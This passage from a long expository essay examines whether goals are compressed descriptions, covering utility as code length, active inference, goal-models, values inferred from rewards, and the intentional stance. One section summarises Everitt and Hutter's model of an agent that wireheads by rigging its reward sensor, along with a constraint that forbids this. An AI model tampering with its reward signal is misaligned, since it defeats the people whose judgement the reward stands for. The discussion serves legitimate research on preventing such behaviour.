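The probabilities in M2 express how strongly the builder prefers one outcome to another, on a scale that his choices between plans don't determine. This makes M2 different from a model in the ordinary sense. One version of M2 puts the probability of finding lumber at 1 in 13 and the other at 1 in 81. If these were forecasts, a few hundred visits to building sites would show which was better. But no number of visits would give the builder a reason to switch versions, or to give up both if every site had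 lumber.

Unlike utility, resemblance depends on the scale a. At a = 2, the certain house and the coin flip are equally far from M2, at 0.34 bits each. For any larger a, the certain house is closer. As a grows, the probability M2 assigns to a house approaches 1, and the credit for unpredictability becomes negligible.

M2 need not be a model in anyone's head either. Wentworth told a reader who took it to be the agent's picture of the world that neither distribution is the optimiser's own. M1 is an outside observer's model, and M2 specifies what the world is moving towards, whether or not a distinct optimiser is moving it. The result therefore applies to the builder even if he has never thought about probabilities. It does not show whether he has a goal representation, meaning an internal state that specifies the house and helps to get it built.

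### Objections to the restatement

One commenter thought the article's title was true only in a degenerate sense that couldn't imply much. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and someone dislikes a quarter of the states, chosen at random, and likes all the others equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits. Satisfying this preference therefore shortens the description by less than half a bit, however much the person cares about it.

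Wentworth regarded this as a strength. A preference that three quarters of all states satisfy is easy to satisfy and seldom conflicts with what others want, so it should count for few bits. He added that a number of bits can be large or small in itself, whereas a change in utility can't, because utilities have no natural unit. That argument holds when bits measure the share of states that would satisfy an all-or-nothing preference, but not when they measure code lengths in M2, because replacing a pile of lumber with a house saves 3 bits if a is 1 and 6 bits if a is 2.

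The commenter also denied that bits measure effort. In the commenter's example, ten heavy rocks lie in front of a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Both goals narrow down the rocks' positions equally, but the second takes more lifting. Wentworth answered that the energy spent on lifting could have served other goals elsewhere, so the accounting should include the rest of the world. The commenter replied that the same energy could turn either one huge stone die or a thousand small ones to a chosen face, with very different savings in bits. The commenter seems right that bits measure neither effort nor importance, but this doesn't affect the equivalence, which concerns only which action comes out best.

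Another reader wanted a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, to keep pigeons in. Every extra hole makes the wall more complicated, so the reader asked how building it could count as shortening a description. Wentworth answered that one could use a code in which smooth walls have even longer descriptions. A description in this sense is short because the code's designer made it short, even if the wall it describes is complicated.

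A goal with no upper limit, like the pigeon keeper's, causes a more technical problem. If utility equals the number of paperclips in the world, with no maximum, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so dividing by it doesn't give a probability distribution. Wentworth's solution is to cap the number of paperclips and then raise the cap. A world with ten paperclips takes about 1 bit to describe with a cap of 10, and about 991 bits with a cap of 1,000. Each additional paperclip saves exactly one bit under either cap, so comparisons between outcomes stay the same as the cap goes to infinity, but there is no probability distribution in the limit. An agent with this goal can always move towards a better world, but there is no preferred world for the actual one to resemble.

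Wentworth argues that the restatement gives utilities a built-in meaning beyond a preference ordering, and that it might help base the theory of agents on information theory. The second hope may be justified, but the first claim is harder to accept in the builder's case, because "8/13" gives no more information about houses than "3" did.

### Preferences as expectations

At the end of his article, Wentworth guessed that Karl Friston had probably already said everything in it, and a commenter later confirmed this. Friston is a neuroscientist and the main developer of active inference, a theory that perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between what an organism predicts and what it senses. One term in the theory's formula for planning is the expected code length under a preferred distribution. Friston often builds that distribution by taking the softmax of a utility function,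 which means exponentiating the utilities and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The fractions 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13 came from the same procedure.

Active inference represents an agent's preferences as prior expectations, meaning probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) calls this central to the theory and gives the examples of seeking warmth when cold and water when thirsty. An organism that "expects" to be warm acts to make that expectation true. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes planning as reasoning backward from preferred outcomes to the courses of action most likely to produce them.

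The agent scores each policy, or planned sequence of actions, by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give a formula for each future time step that amounts to

G(π) = D_KL[Q(s | π) ‖ P*(s)] + E[H(P(o | s))] − expected information gain.

Here Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about which state s it will be in if it follows policy π, and P*(s) is the preference distribution, which serves as M2. The first term, the risk, is the divergence between them. The second term, the ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation o that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The last term is what the agent expects to learn about how its environment works.

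The risk measures only resemblance to the preferred world, which is what led the builder to prefer a coin flip, so it should also reward unpredictability. Torresan and colleagues observed this in simulated agents that had to get from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner in four moves, without knowing beforehand what each action did. Six of the 256 possible policies succeed. Agents whose only goal at every step was the final corner came to score some failing policies better than successful ones, because they had rarely tried the failing policies and didn't know where those policies led.

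For example, suppose P* assigns 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A familiar, successful route passes through three wrong squares, each with a risk of 6.64 bits, and then reaches the goal, with a risk of 0.12, for a total of about 20 bits. An untried policy has an even distribution over all nine squares at each step. Its risk is 2.75 bits per step, or 11 bits over four steps, so the agent rates it as better than the familiar route because it doesn't know where the untried policy leads. Expected code length alone would rank the two correctly, at about 20 bits for the familiar route and 24 for the untried one.

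The agents still reached the corner fairly often, partly because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it. Agents with a separate, definite goal for each step did much better, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. A defender of the theory can also defend the credit for unpredictability as useful, since it led the agents to try unfamiliar moves and so learn the layout of the grid. If an agent can see which state it is in, the entropy of its prediction is exactly the information it will gain by looking. That is a fair defence for an agent exploring an unknown maze, but some information is useless, such as the one bit a builder gains by tossing a coin to decide whether to finish a house.

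### The dark room

Friston argues that surprise is always relative to a model. He is the physicist in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a conversation with an information theorist and a philosopher. They discuss the objection that organisms that act to make their sensations predictable should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Sensations in a dark room vary little, but an animal whose model predicts light, food and company will find the room very surprising and leave. Cave-dwelling animals stay because they have different models.

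*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same answer by distinguishing the entropy of an agent's states from their average surprise under the agent's model. Natural selection supplies part of that model, such as an aversion to dehydration. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has revived the objection, arguing that the limited appeal of a dark room shows that there is more to life than reducing surprise. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* again responds that models differ between species and individuals.

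The reply is correct, but Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, objects that if the theorist may choose any model, the principle is true by definition, because any behaviour reduces surprise relative to some model. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium, each of which detects a pink blob. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth infers that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. All four are minimising surprise, differing only in how they assign probabilities. Clark, the philosopher, replies that natural selection would eliminate most such robots. Friston adds that for any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, but Clark doubts that this identifies a single best inhabitant of a wood that many species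 share.

A prisoner who has spent ten years in a dark cell has overwhelming evidence that tomorrow will be dark, and would forecast darkness if asked. According to the reply, he nevertheless finds the darkness surprising, because it is improbable under the expectations that make up his preferences. So he must have two sets of expectations, and the formula for expected free energy contains both. Q is the forecast, which the agent revises as it learns, and P* is the preference, which stays fixed in most of these models. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the related point that adding preferences to the model changes what counts as minimising free energy. Without them, an agent only needs beliefs that fit the world.

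Someone or something also has to supply P*. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying P* is in effect the same task as designing a reward function, and that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from free-energy minimisation alone. On this evidence, active inference expresses goals in the notation of beliefs without reducing them to beliefs. This leaves it no worse off than utility theory, which also predicts nothing until somebody supplies the utilities.

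Beliefs and preferences can still influence each other. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) extends the preference distribution to cover the agent's own beliefs, so that an agent can prefer one belief to another. The agent then balances how much it likes a belief against how far that belief is from what it believed before. A driver who likes to think of himself as careful may need several accidents to change his mind. His belief is still supposed to match the world, but his preference makes it less accurate.

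### Ideals without scores

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes that a goal can be a richer model than the numbers 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, which contain no information about walls or roofs. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how someone wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate because he doesn't claim to know what a world model is. He draws on the same family of theories as active inference, but isn't satisfied with defining a model by the observations it predicts. That definition leaves out what happens inside the model, just as defining a parliament as something that produces laws leaves out the bargaining inside it.

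Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep. A utility function typically assigns a number to every possible state of the world, using fairly simple features such as how much people consume. An architect with a goal-model of a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together. She may not know how to score a very different cathedral, or what chance of one cathedral she would trade for a chance of another, but she can still see what is wrong with the building in front of her and change it. Ngo compares this to a rocket locked on to a target, which corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

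Ngo also thinks that goal-models make sense of the "distance" between a belief and a goal, and that utility functions don't. He has a point, because utilities alone don't determine a single distance. Wentworth's result turns any utility function over finitely many outcomes into a distribution, and the divergence from that distribution is a kind of distance, but it depends on the value of a, which the utilities don't settle. For example, a site that is certain to have only lumber on it is 3.70 bits from M2 if a is 1, and 6.34 bits if a is 2.

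Local guidance isn't enough when the goal is far away. In Ngo's example, a high school student who wants to run a large company can't get there by small corrections and first has to choose between plans based on how likely they are to work. Ngo suggests that even these choices may be a way of maintaining an identity, such as being a successful person, and that people sometimes avoid evidence against their identities. When a commenter asked where identities come from, he answered that new ones have to fit earlier ones, and that the process ultimately goes back to past rewards.

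The architect will also face choices that her ideal doesn't settle. If she can afford only the spire or the carved doors, she has to rank two imperfect cathedrals, and her rankings of nearby options could be written as a small utility function. One commenter on Ngo's post explains this by comparing a goal-model to a program's source code and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. One can sometimes compute part of the table from the code, but the table doesn't show how the code works. The commenter expects this difference to matter most when people discover that something they valued doesn't exist. The table has no entry for that case, but a goal-model might show why the thing mattered and what could replace it.

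However, to act well, an agent needs a model of what its actions cause as well as a detailed model of the world it wants. Another commenter described decision transformers, AI systems that learn to predict how games unfold and then choose moves by predicting what a player who goes on to win would do. They play decently without a utility function, but they don't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to a win. Someone who wants to be rich could make the same mistake by picturing himself winning a lottery jackpot and asking what he must have done the day before. He would buy a ticket because every jackpot winner has one, but the ticket would be very unlikely to win, and he would probably do better to save the money.

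Suppose the builder buys a street of empty plots, each with a pile of lumber on it. A code designed for M2 with a = 1 uses 3.70 bits to describe each plot, while a code designed for the street as it stands would need none, because every plot is the same. M2 therefore describes the street poorly. As the builder puts up the houses, the same code comes to need only 0.70 bits per plot, because the street has changed. A goal can have the same form as a description, but it describes a state of the world that the agent is trying to produce.

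## Goals as summaries of rewards, behaviour or other existing records

The builder's street of houses did not exist when he set out to build it, but some of what made him want it already existed, such as the pleasure he had taken in earlier houses. Perhaps a goal summarises a record of such things. Suppose a cook reads a year of customer reviews, concludes that most customers find the soup too salty, and decides to make tomorrow's soup less salty. If the reviews turn out to be forgeries, the cook's conclusion may well be false. The cook then has less reason to want a less salty soup, but wanting one isn't false, because the goal came from the reviews without being about them. Theories on which goals compress rewards or behaviour have to show that goals are about those records as well as derived from them.

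### Rewards as evidence about values

People often talk as though they could be wrong about what they want. A woman might say that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer until she tried it. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally and argue that people have beliefs about their own values, which they revise in light of evidence. It is hard to see where this evidence could come from, since facts about how the world is don't seem to settle how it should be. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it comes from the brain's reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust.

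In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste, and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he hears that they are very healthy, he raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever his values, and partly reverses the earlier reduction.

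The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 50% chance that he disvalues escamoles. If he does, he will feel disgust with probability 0.8, and if he doesn't, with probability 0.1. Feeling disgust then raises his estimate from 50% to 89%. But if he also has an automatic aversion to insects, which alone would produce disgust with probability 0.9, the two probabilities of disgust become 0.98 and 0.91, and feeling it raises his estimate from 50% to only 52%.

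### The object on the screen

If rewards are evidence about values, values must be something other than the rewards. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. A one-off computer program generated the pictures, so no squirgle exists. Viewers can still recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle counts as "a thing" because the pictures compress well as many views of one object, and anyone who refuses to use the concept will have more trouble predicting the screen.

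Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are real in the same sense. The rewards play the role of the pictures, and the values are whatever consistent valuation accounts for the rewards most compactly. Nothing in the outside world corresponds to that valuation. They propose that the person's own brain does the compressing, and that an estimate of the person's values is mistaken if a different valuation accounts for the rewards better. They admit that the rewards might not compress well in this way, and say that a sceptic who denies there is anything for the person to be right or wrong about would then be entirely correct. They offer no measurements of how well the rewards compress.

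The comparison lets Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. If one squirgle turns into another, the earlier and later pictures show different objects. If a viewer notices a feathery patch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Ageing and pregnancy change people's rewards over long periods, so Wentworth and Lorell say they change people's values. Someone who thinks he values power may feel unexpectedly squeamish when he has to step on others to get it. If he would have felt squeamish at any earlier time too, he has learned something about his values rather than changed them.

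Code lengths make this test more precise. Suppose a man has drunk 100 cups of coffee, enjoying the first 50 and disliking the rest. A code that treats each cup as a coin toss needs 100 bits to record which cups he enjoyed. Stating when he stopped enjoying coffee takes fewer than 7 bits, so a change in values is a good summary of the record. If he had disliked every cup but only admitted it after the fiftieth, the record would contain no switch for a change in values to explain.

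### Drugs and broken screens

Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a fault in a television. If the left half of the screen goes blue, viewers will suspect a fault in the set rather than conclude that half the squirgle has become a blue square. Similarly, people know that drugs interfere with reward signals, so the drug explains a rush better than a sudden change in values does.

A commenter replied that some people say they love a drug, while others say it hijacks their reward system. The commenter attributed the difference to whether people like the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Those who dislike it describe the urge as an intrusion. The commenter also described someone whose allergy pill makes him more and more tired, until he gives up on his work and goes to bed. The pill caused the tiredness, but at some point he stopped treating the tiredness as interference and wanted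 to sleep. A reply in the thread said this fits the theory, because a person's model of the world includes a model of himself. He can value the drug and the thought of pursuing it differently because they produce different rewards.

That answer accounts for the two groups, but it does not show that the drug's rewards are the unreliable ones, since a rush that follows every dose is quite regular. The best compression of the whole record might well use two causes, one for the drug and one for everything else, but compression alone doesn't determine which of the two is the person's values. A viewer can call the blue half of the screen a fault because televisions have a purpose. A reply in the same thread rules out appealing to a similar purpose that evolution gave reward signals. It holds that a person's values are what evolution actually wrote into the reward stream, whatever it "intended"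 to write.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an idealised model of an artificial agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function. A principal, such as a chess judge, has a utility function u*, observes the state of the world s, and issues the reward u*(s). The agent doesn't know u* and receives only a signal r, which will differ from the principal's reward if the agent has tampered with its own sensor. Tampering with the sensor to get a high reading is called wireheading. The agent begins with a probability C(u) for each candidate utility function u, and when it receives r in state s, it keeps the candidates for which u(s) = r.

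An agent that learns about utility in this way will still wirehead. Suppose it has two equally likely candidates, one of which gives the present position 1 and the other −1. With an honest sensor, it expects a value of 0. If it rigs the sensor to read 1, it expects to "learn" that the position is worth 1, so it prefers to rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would. Their remedy is to allow only actions after which the agent's forecast of the signal, B(r | s), equals the probability C(r | s) implied by its beliefs about u*. Rigging the sensor makes the forecast of a 1 certain, while C still gives it a probability of 1/2, so the rule forbids the action. Under this rule the value of an action a becomes

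V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

summed over states and candidate utility functions. The signal r has dropped out.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people avoid wireheading because they have beliefs about their values. Everitt and Hutter's result implies that such beliefs are not enough to prevent wireheading without a further constraint. The two models also differ in what the beliefs are about. In Everitt and Hutter's model, a judge has a utility function whether or not the agent ever receives a reward, so the agent's beliefs are about something outside the agent. Wentworth and Lorell's model has no judge, and so no original reward to compare with a corrupted one.

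### The salt-starved rat

Rewards also depend on the state of the body. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge on rats that had never been short of salt. A small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dread the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any spray, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

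A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* argued that its theory fails to distinguish value from reward, using an example from Byrnes in which rats' reward for salt went from negative to positive. The commenter found it more insightful to say that the rats had valued a stable bodily state all along. The reply was that the theory allows this reading. The rats valued bodily balance if a constant concern for it gives the more compact account of their rewards, but their values changed if two successive valuations give a better one.

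This has the odd consequence that whether a rat's values changed can depend on how many switches the record contains, even if nothing in the rat's brain is different. Suppose a record covers 100 tastes of salt, and a rule linking the value of salt to the body's needs takes 20 bits to state. The alternative to stating the rule is to list the times when the value switched. One time takes about 7 bits, so after one injection the shorter account is that the rat's values changed. Three times take about 17 bits and four take about 22, so after the fourth switch the shorter account is that its values never changed. A defender can say that the early conclusion was a poor estimate based on too little data, but then the rat's values are whatever would compress a longer record, most of which doesn't exist yet.

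The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the view that a goal summarises past rewards, because every reward for salt before the injection had been bad. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive a prediction that salt is about to arrive and, when the body is short of salt, respond with a positive signal. If he is right, the rat gets new evidence as soon as the stick appears, and Wentworth and Lorell can count it. However, the rule that produced the signal came from the rat's genes, so it might summarise what kept the rat's ancestors alive, but not anything this rat had experienced.

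Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave sugar-water and pulling a chain gave food pellets. The experimenters later tested them when they were thirsty and no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously had pellets and sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. So the rats needed experience to learn that sugar-water is especially good when they are thirsty.

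On the compressed-reward view, one could say that the first group of rats was mistaken about its values, since sugar-water would have been more rewarding than their behaviour suggested. Wentworth and Lorell might not say this of rats, which may only have adapted to their surroundings, because they distinguish a system that adapts from one that has a map of something and corrects it.

In a related study by Balleine, rats that had learned to press a lever when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom went to the food compartment that the lever opened. Within seconds, the same rat acted as though food was worth working for and then as though it wasn't. Byrnes suggests that the predictions the innate circuits rely on fade quickly when an outcome is even a few steps away. The result shows that what an animal pursues can differ from any simple summary of what rewards it. The rats'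 rewards may still have been consistent, since a mouthful of food might have been unwelcome throughout.

### Behaviour and the observer's summary

An observer usually can't measure a rat's rewards but can watch what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that people predict many systems by taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every bit. On this view, an observer who says "the rat wants salt" is compressing a long record of movements. If that description predicts badly or another one does better, the mistake is the observer's rather than the rat's.

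In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by its reactions to inputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better description. For a thermostat, "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Describing AlphaGo's policy network, part of a program that plays the board game Go, as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

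Their observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal odds. M_g is the average probability that the candidate agents give to the observed actions, and M_d is the average for the candidate devices. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Since the ideal code length is minus the logarithm of the probability, this amounts to asking which kind of description gives the shorter code. Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle that they steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent wanted one of the balloons and occasionally made a wrong move. Each device chose its next move from its last move and the cell in front of it. Converted into bits, the code lengths were:

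| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 93 | 44 |
| At random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The difference of about 10 bits for the magenta balloon gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path with a change of target looks like an agent's only if the observer allows for changes of goal. With a fixed goal, the agent description takes 133 bits, more than the device description. Listing 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits, and neither description of the random path is shorter, so by Dennett's test that path has no pattern. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device,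 because it considers only agents and devices.

The result also depends on what the observer is given. The agent descriptions aren't penalised for using the map of the grid or for working out the best routes. Orseau and colleagues note that in one general version of the method this could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They call the probability subjective and say it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, likewise denies that there is an observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

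### Too many goals for one path

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for every outcome is a trivial solution, because it makes every action optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour. Compression excludes that answer, because an observer who thinks all four moves are equally good needs 2 bits to encode each one. It also counts against adding a dislike of some balloon that the triangle never went near, which takes extra bits to state and doesn't help predict the triangle's moves.

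The same behaviour can fit opposite goals. A perfect planner that wants the magenta balloon moves exactly like a planner that wants to avoid it but always chooses the worst action for its own goal. The second description is hardly longer, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple descriptions doesn't in general pick out the reasonable combination of planner and goal. Orseau and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by considering only four goals and one kind of planner. Even so, for about 16 steps of the path on which the triangle changed its target, their observer could rule out the magenta balloon but could not distinguish among the other three.

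A short description in terms of maximising or minimising something may also have little to do with wanting. Light travelling from a lamp to a fish in a pond takes the quickest path, bending at the surface because it moves more slowly in water. "Minimise travel time" describes this path very briefly, but light isn't trying to save time. A defender of Dennett can reply that the law of refraction is just as short and mentions no destination, so light is at best a borderline case, like the thermostat.

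That reply helps less with complicated systems. We could probably write a formula that describes a language model's workings as minimising some quantity defined on its internal numbers. Even if that formula were fairly short and predicted every word, we could not learn from it what a character in one of the model's stories wanted, or what the model would do over the long run. A defender could sensibly insist that a goal be stated in terms of ordinary things such as balloons and salt, but this adds a requirement to compression.

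In the comments on jbkjr's post, Rohin Shah raised a related objection while discussing the dangers of AI. Even if the intentional stance has predicted a system well in every situation so far, one still needs a reason to expect it to work in a situation unlike any of them. jbkjr answered that one can require a description to hold in new situations, but agreed that justifying this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah accepted that. The record of behaviour alone therefore does not support predictions about new kinds of situations, which are the ones for which people most want to know a system's goals.

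### How learners compress what counts as success

Experiments on people give more direct evidence that some compression happens inside the agent. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) asked students to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two unfamiliar images labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal image, which participants then collected by pressing a separate key.

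Molinaro and Collins propose that people at first hold the goal image in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. With consistent practice, they replace the image with a simple rule, such as "goal images are purple", and store the rule in long-term memory. The learner compresses the set of outcomes that count as success, and the rule is mistaken if it misclassifies one of them.

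In the first experiment, with 54 participants in the analysis, each goal block used one, two, three or four pairs of images. Learning got worse as the number of pairs rose, and even with one pair it was worse than with points. Yet participants were about as accurate at collecting goal images as at collecting points, so they generally recognised success. Interference between the images could still have made learning worse, so the second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number of goal images and their frequency constant.

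The images were eight figures that varied in shape, colour and fill, and four of them were goals. In compressible blocks, a single feature determined which figures were goals. For example, all the filled figures might be goals. In incompressible blocks, participants had to consider all three features. There are 70 ways to choose four goals from eight figures, so specifying an arbitrary choice takes about 6.1 bits. Only six of the 70 depend on a single feature, and specifying one of those takes about 2.6 bits. Participants learned the keys significantly better in the compressible blocks (p = 0.002), although nobody had told them to look for a rule.

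Molinaro and Collins classify the incompressible blocks as a classic type of problem in which no single feature helps. Their printed example doesn't quite fit, since the rule "circles are goals" would sort six of its eight figures correctly. If participants used such approximate rules, the experiment compared an exact short rule with an approximate one, and some compression may have happened in both kinds of block.

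Four further experiments, two of them reanalyses of earlier data, rule out some simpler explanations:

- When the goal image changed on every trial, participants chose the right key 67% of the time, against 80% with points.
- When one pair of images served throughout, the figures were 77% and 80%, and the gap had almost disappeared by the end of each block. Participants also came to like the goal image more than the other one.
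- Repeating some goal images more often than others had no overall effect on learning.
- When the same image was sometimes the goal and sometimes the nongoal, accuracy was 55%, against 62% when the labels stayed the same.

The evidence for the rule is indirect. Participants who collected goal images faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in it, which fits the idea that automatic recognition leaves more capacity for learning. But this is a correlation, and the experiments did not measure the compressed rules themselves. Molinaro and Collins say it is unknown how people create such rules, and that nobody has tested whether lossy ones cause systematic mistakes with new outcomes. They also connect their results with "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for coming to pursue a simple measure and neglecting the richer values it stood for.

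### Learned from a record, or about it

Suppose a participant concludes that goal figures are filled, and the experimenter then announces that the labels were wrong. The participant's belief about which figures count as goals was false. But when pressing a key to get a filled figure, the participant was aiming at the next figure, not the ones already seen. The participant learned what to aim at from the earlier figures, much as the cook learned from the reviews.

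A goal that exists only in an observer's summary is also about something other than the moves it summarises. Describing the path on which the triangle changed its target takes 93 bits if the observer treats the triangle as a device and 44 bits if the observer treats it as an agent. The agent description is shorter partly because it mentions a balloon that the triangle never reached.

A follower of Dennett can reply that if "the triangle wants the green balloon" is true, the pattern in the triangle's movements makes it true, and the behaviour is not evidence of some further, hidden goal. This view is coherent, but it is about what makes the attribution true, and the thing the triangle is said to want is still a balloon.

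Wentworth and Lorell can resist more strongly, because on their account the record of rewards bears on whether someone is pursuing the right thing. The man who chased power despite his squeamishness made a mistake, as his own rewards show. They contradict his belief that he values power even when it does so much harm to others. They don't contradict his desire for power, which can be unwise but isn't false, though it seems natural to say that his goal was wrong too.

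The view that goals summarise a record depends partly on whether the record determines what a person's values are or only provides evidence of them. A reply in the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to the temperature of a gas in a statistical model. Someone who knew the velocity of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. With 200 velocities along one direction, the uncertainty would be about 10%. If values are like that, even a complete record of rewards is only evidence, and a belief about values isn't just a summary of the record.

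Another commenter imagined a person who loses all reward signals but has a device for programming new ones. The person would probably use old values to decide which rewards to restore, so the commenter doubted that rewards define values. The reply compared the rewards to a company's database and the remembered values to a temporary copy. Engineers can rebuild a lost database from the copy, but the database is normally still the authoritative record. This describes the normal case fairly, but the person in the commenter's example has values and, for the moment, no rewards for them to summarise. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), also argues that identifying an agent's values with its representations of reward or of expected value is incomplete.

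Suppose a neuroscientist measures a woman's rewards for a year and arrives at the same compact valuation that she has reached by reflection, one that ranks time outdoors very highly. If next year's rewards don't fit, both should revise their estimates. But if the valuation is right and the woman works in a basement, she has a reason to look for another job, while the neuroscientist has no reason to change the summary.

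## How a purpose decides what a summary keeps

Any short account of that woman's year leaves out most of it. A friend helping her look for a job would want the account to mention how much she likes being outdoors, while a friend cooking her a birthday dinner would rather know what she likes to eat. Information theory makes this dependence on purpose exact.

### Choosing what counts as an error

The scout had four possible messages about the airfield, "empty" (probability 1/2), "fighters only" (1/4), "bombers only" (1/8) and "both" (1/8), and could send a single bit. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, which he outlined in 1948 and developed in 1959, starts from a distortion function d(x, x̂). This is the cost of the receiver believing x̂ when the truth is x. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per message that keep the average cost at or below D:

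R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all codes with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The mutual information I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂) measures how much the received version reduces uncertainty about the original. Getting close to the minimum may require encoding many messages together.

The probabilities describe the airfield, but d depends on which mistakes matter to the receiver. If d is 1 for every wrong message, keeping it at zero takes the full 1.75 bits. If d is above zero only for mistakes about bombers, 0.81 bits are enough. A general who can tolerate being wrong about bombers 5% of the time needs only 0.52 bits.

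The distortion function also changes which report is best. The table shows how often the general is wrong when he makes his best guess from each report.

| Report | Wrong about the exact message | Wrong about bombers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Empty or not | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bombers or not | 3/8 | 0 |

"Empty or not" is the better report for a general who wants the exact message, but it doesn't reduce his errors about bombers. When the field isn't empty, there is an even chance of bombers, so he is still wrong about them a quarter of the time, just as he would be if he always assumed there were none.

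### Relevance as information about something

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a method called the information bottleneck, which asks for a relevant variable instead of a table of costs. One chooses a variable Y and looks for the summary T of X that minimises

I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y).

I(X; T) is how much information the summary T retains about X, and I(T; Y) is how much it contains about Y. The number β sets how many bits about X are worth retaining for each bit about Y. If Y is whether there are bombers, the summary "bombers or not" retains 0.81 bits, all of them about Y. The summary "empty or not" retains 1 bit but contains only 0.31 bits about Y. If Y is instead whether there are fighters, "bombers or not" contains less than 0.02 bits about Y.

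The method in effect creates its own distortion function, in which summarising x as t produces a distortion of D_KL[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t)]. Two states with the same implications for Y can therefore share a description without any distortion. Choosing Y plays the same role as choosing the questions in Millidge's measure of error.

The number of bits a report gives about Y still doesn't measure how useful the report is. "Empty or not" gives 0.31 bits about bombers, yet it was worthless to a general who minds false alarms and missed bombers equally. The same report helps a general who considers missed bombers ten times as bad as a false alarm. Without a report, he should always assume that there are bombers, and his average loss is 0.75, counting a false alarm as 1. "Empty or not" lets him assume there are no bombers whenever the field is empty, which cuts his average loss to 0.25.

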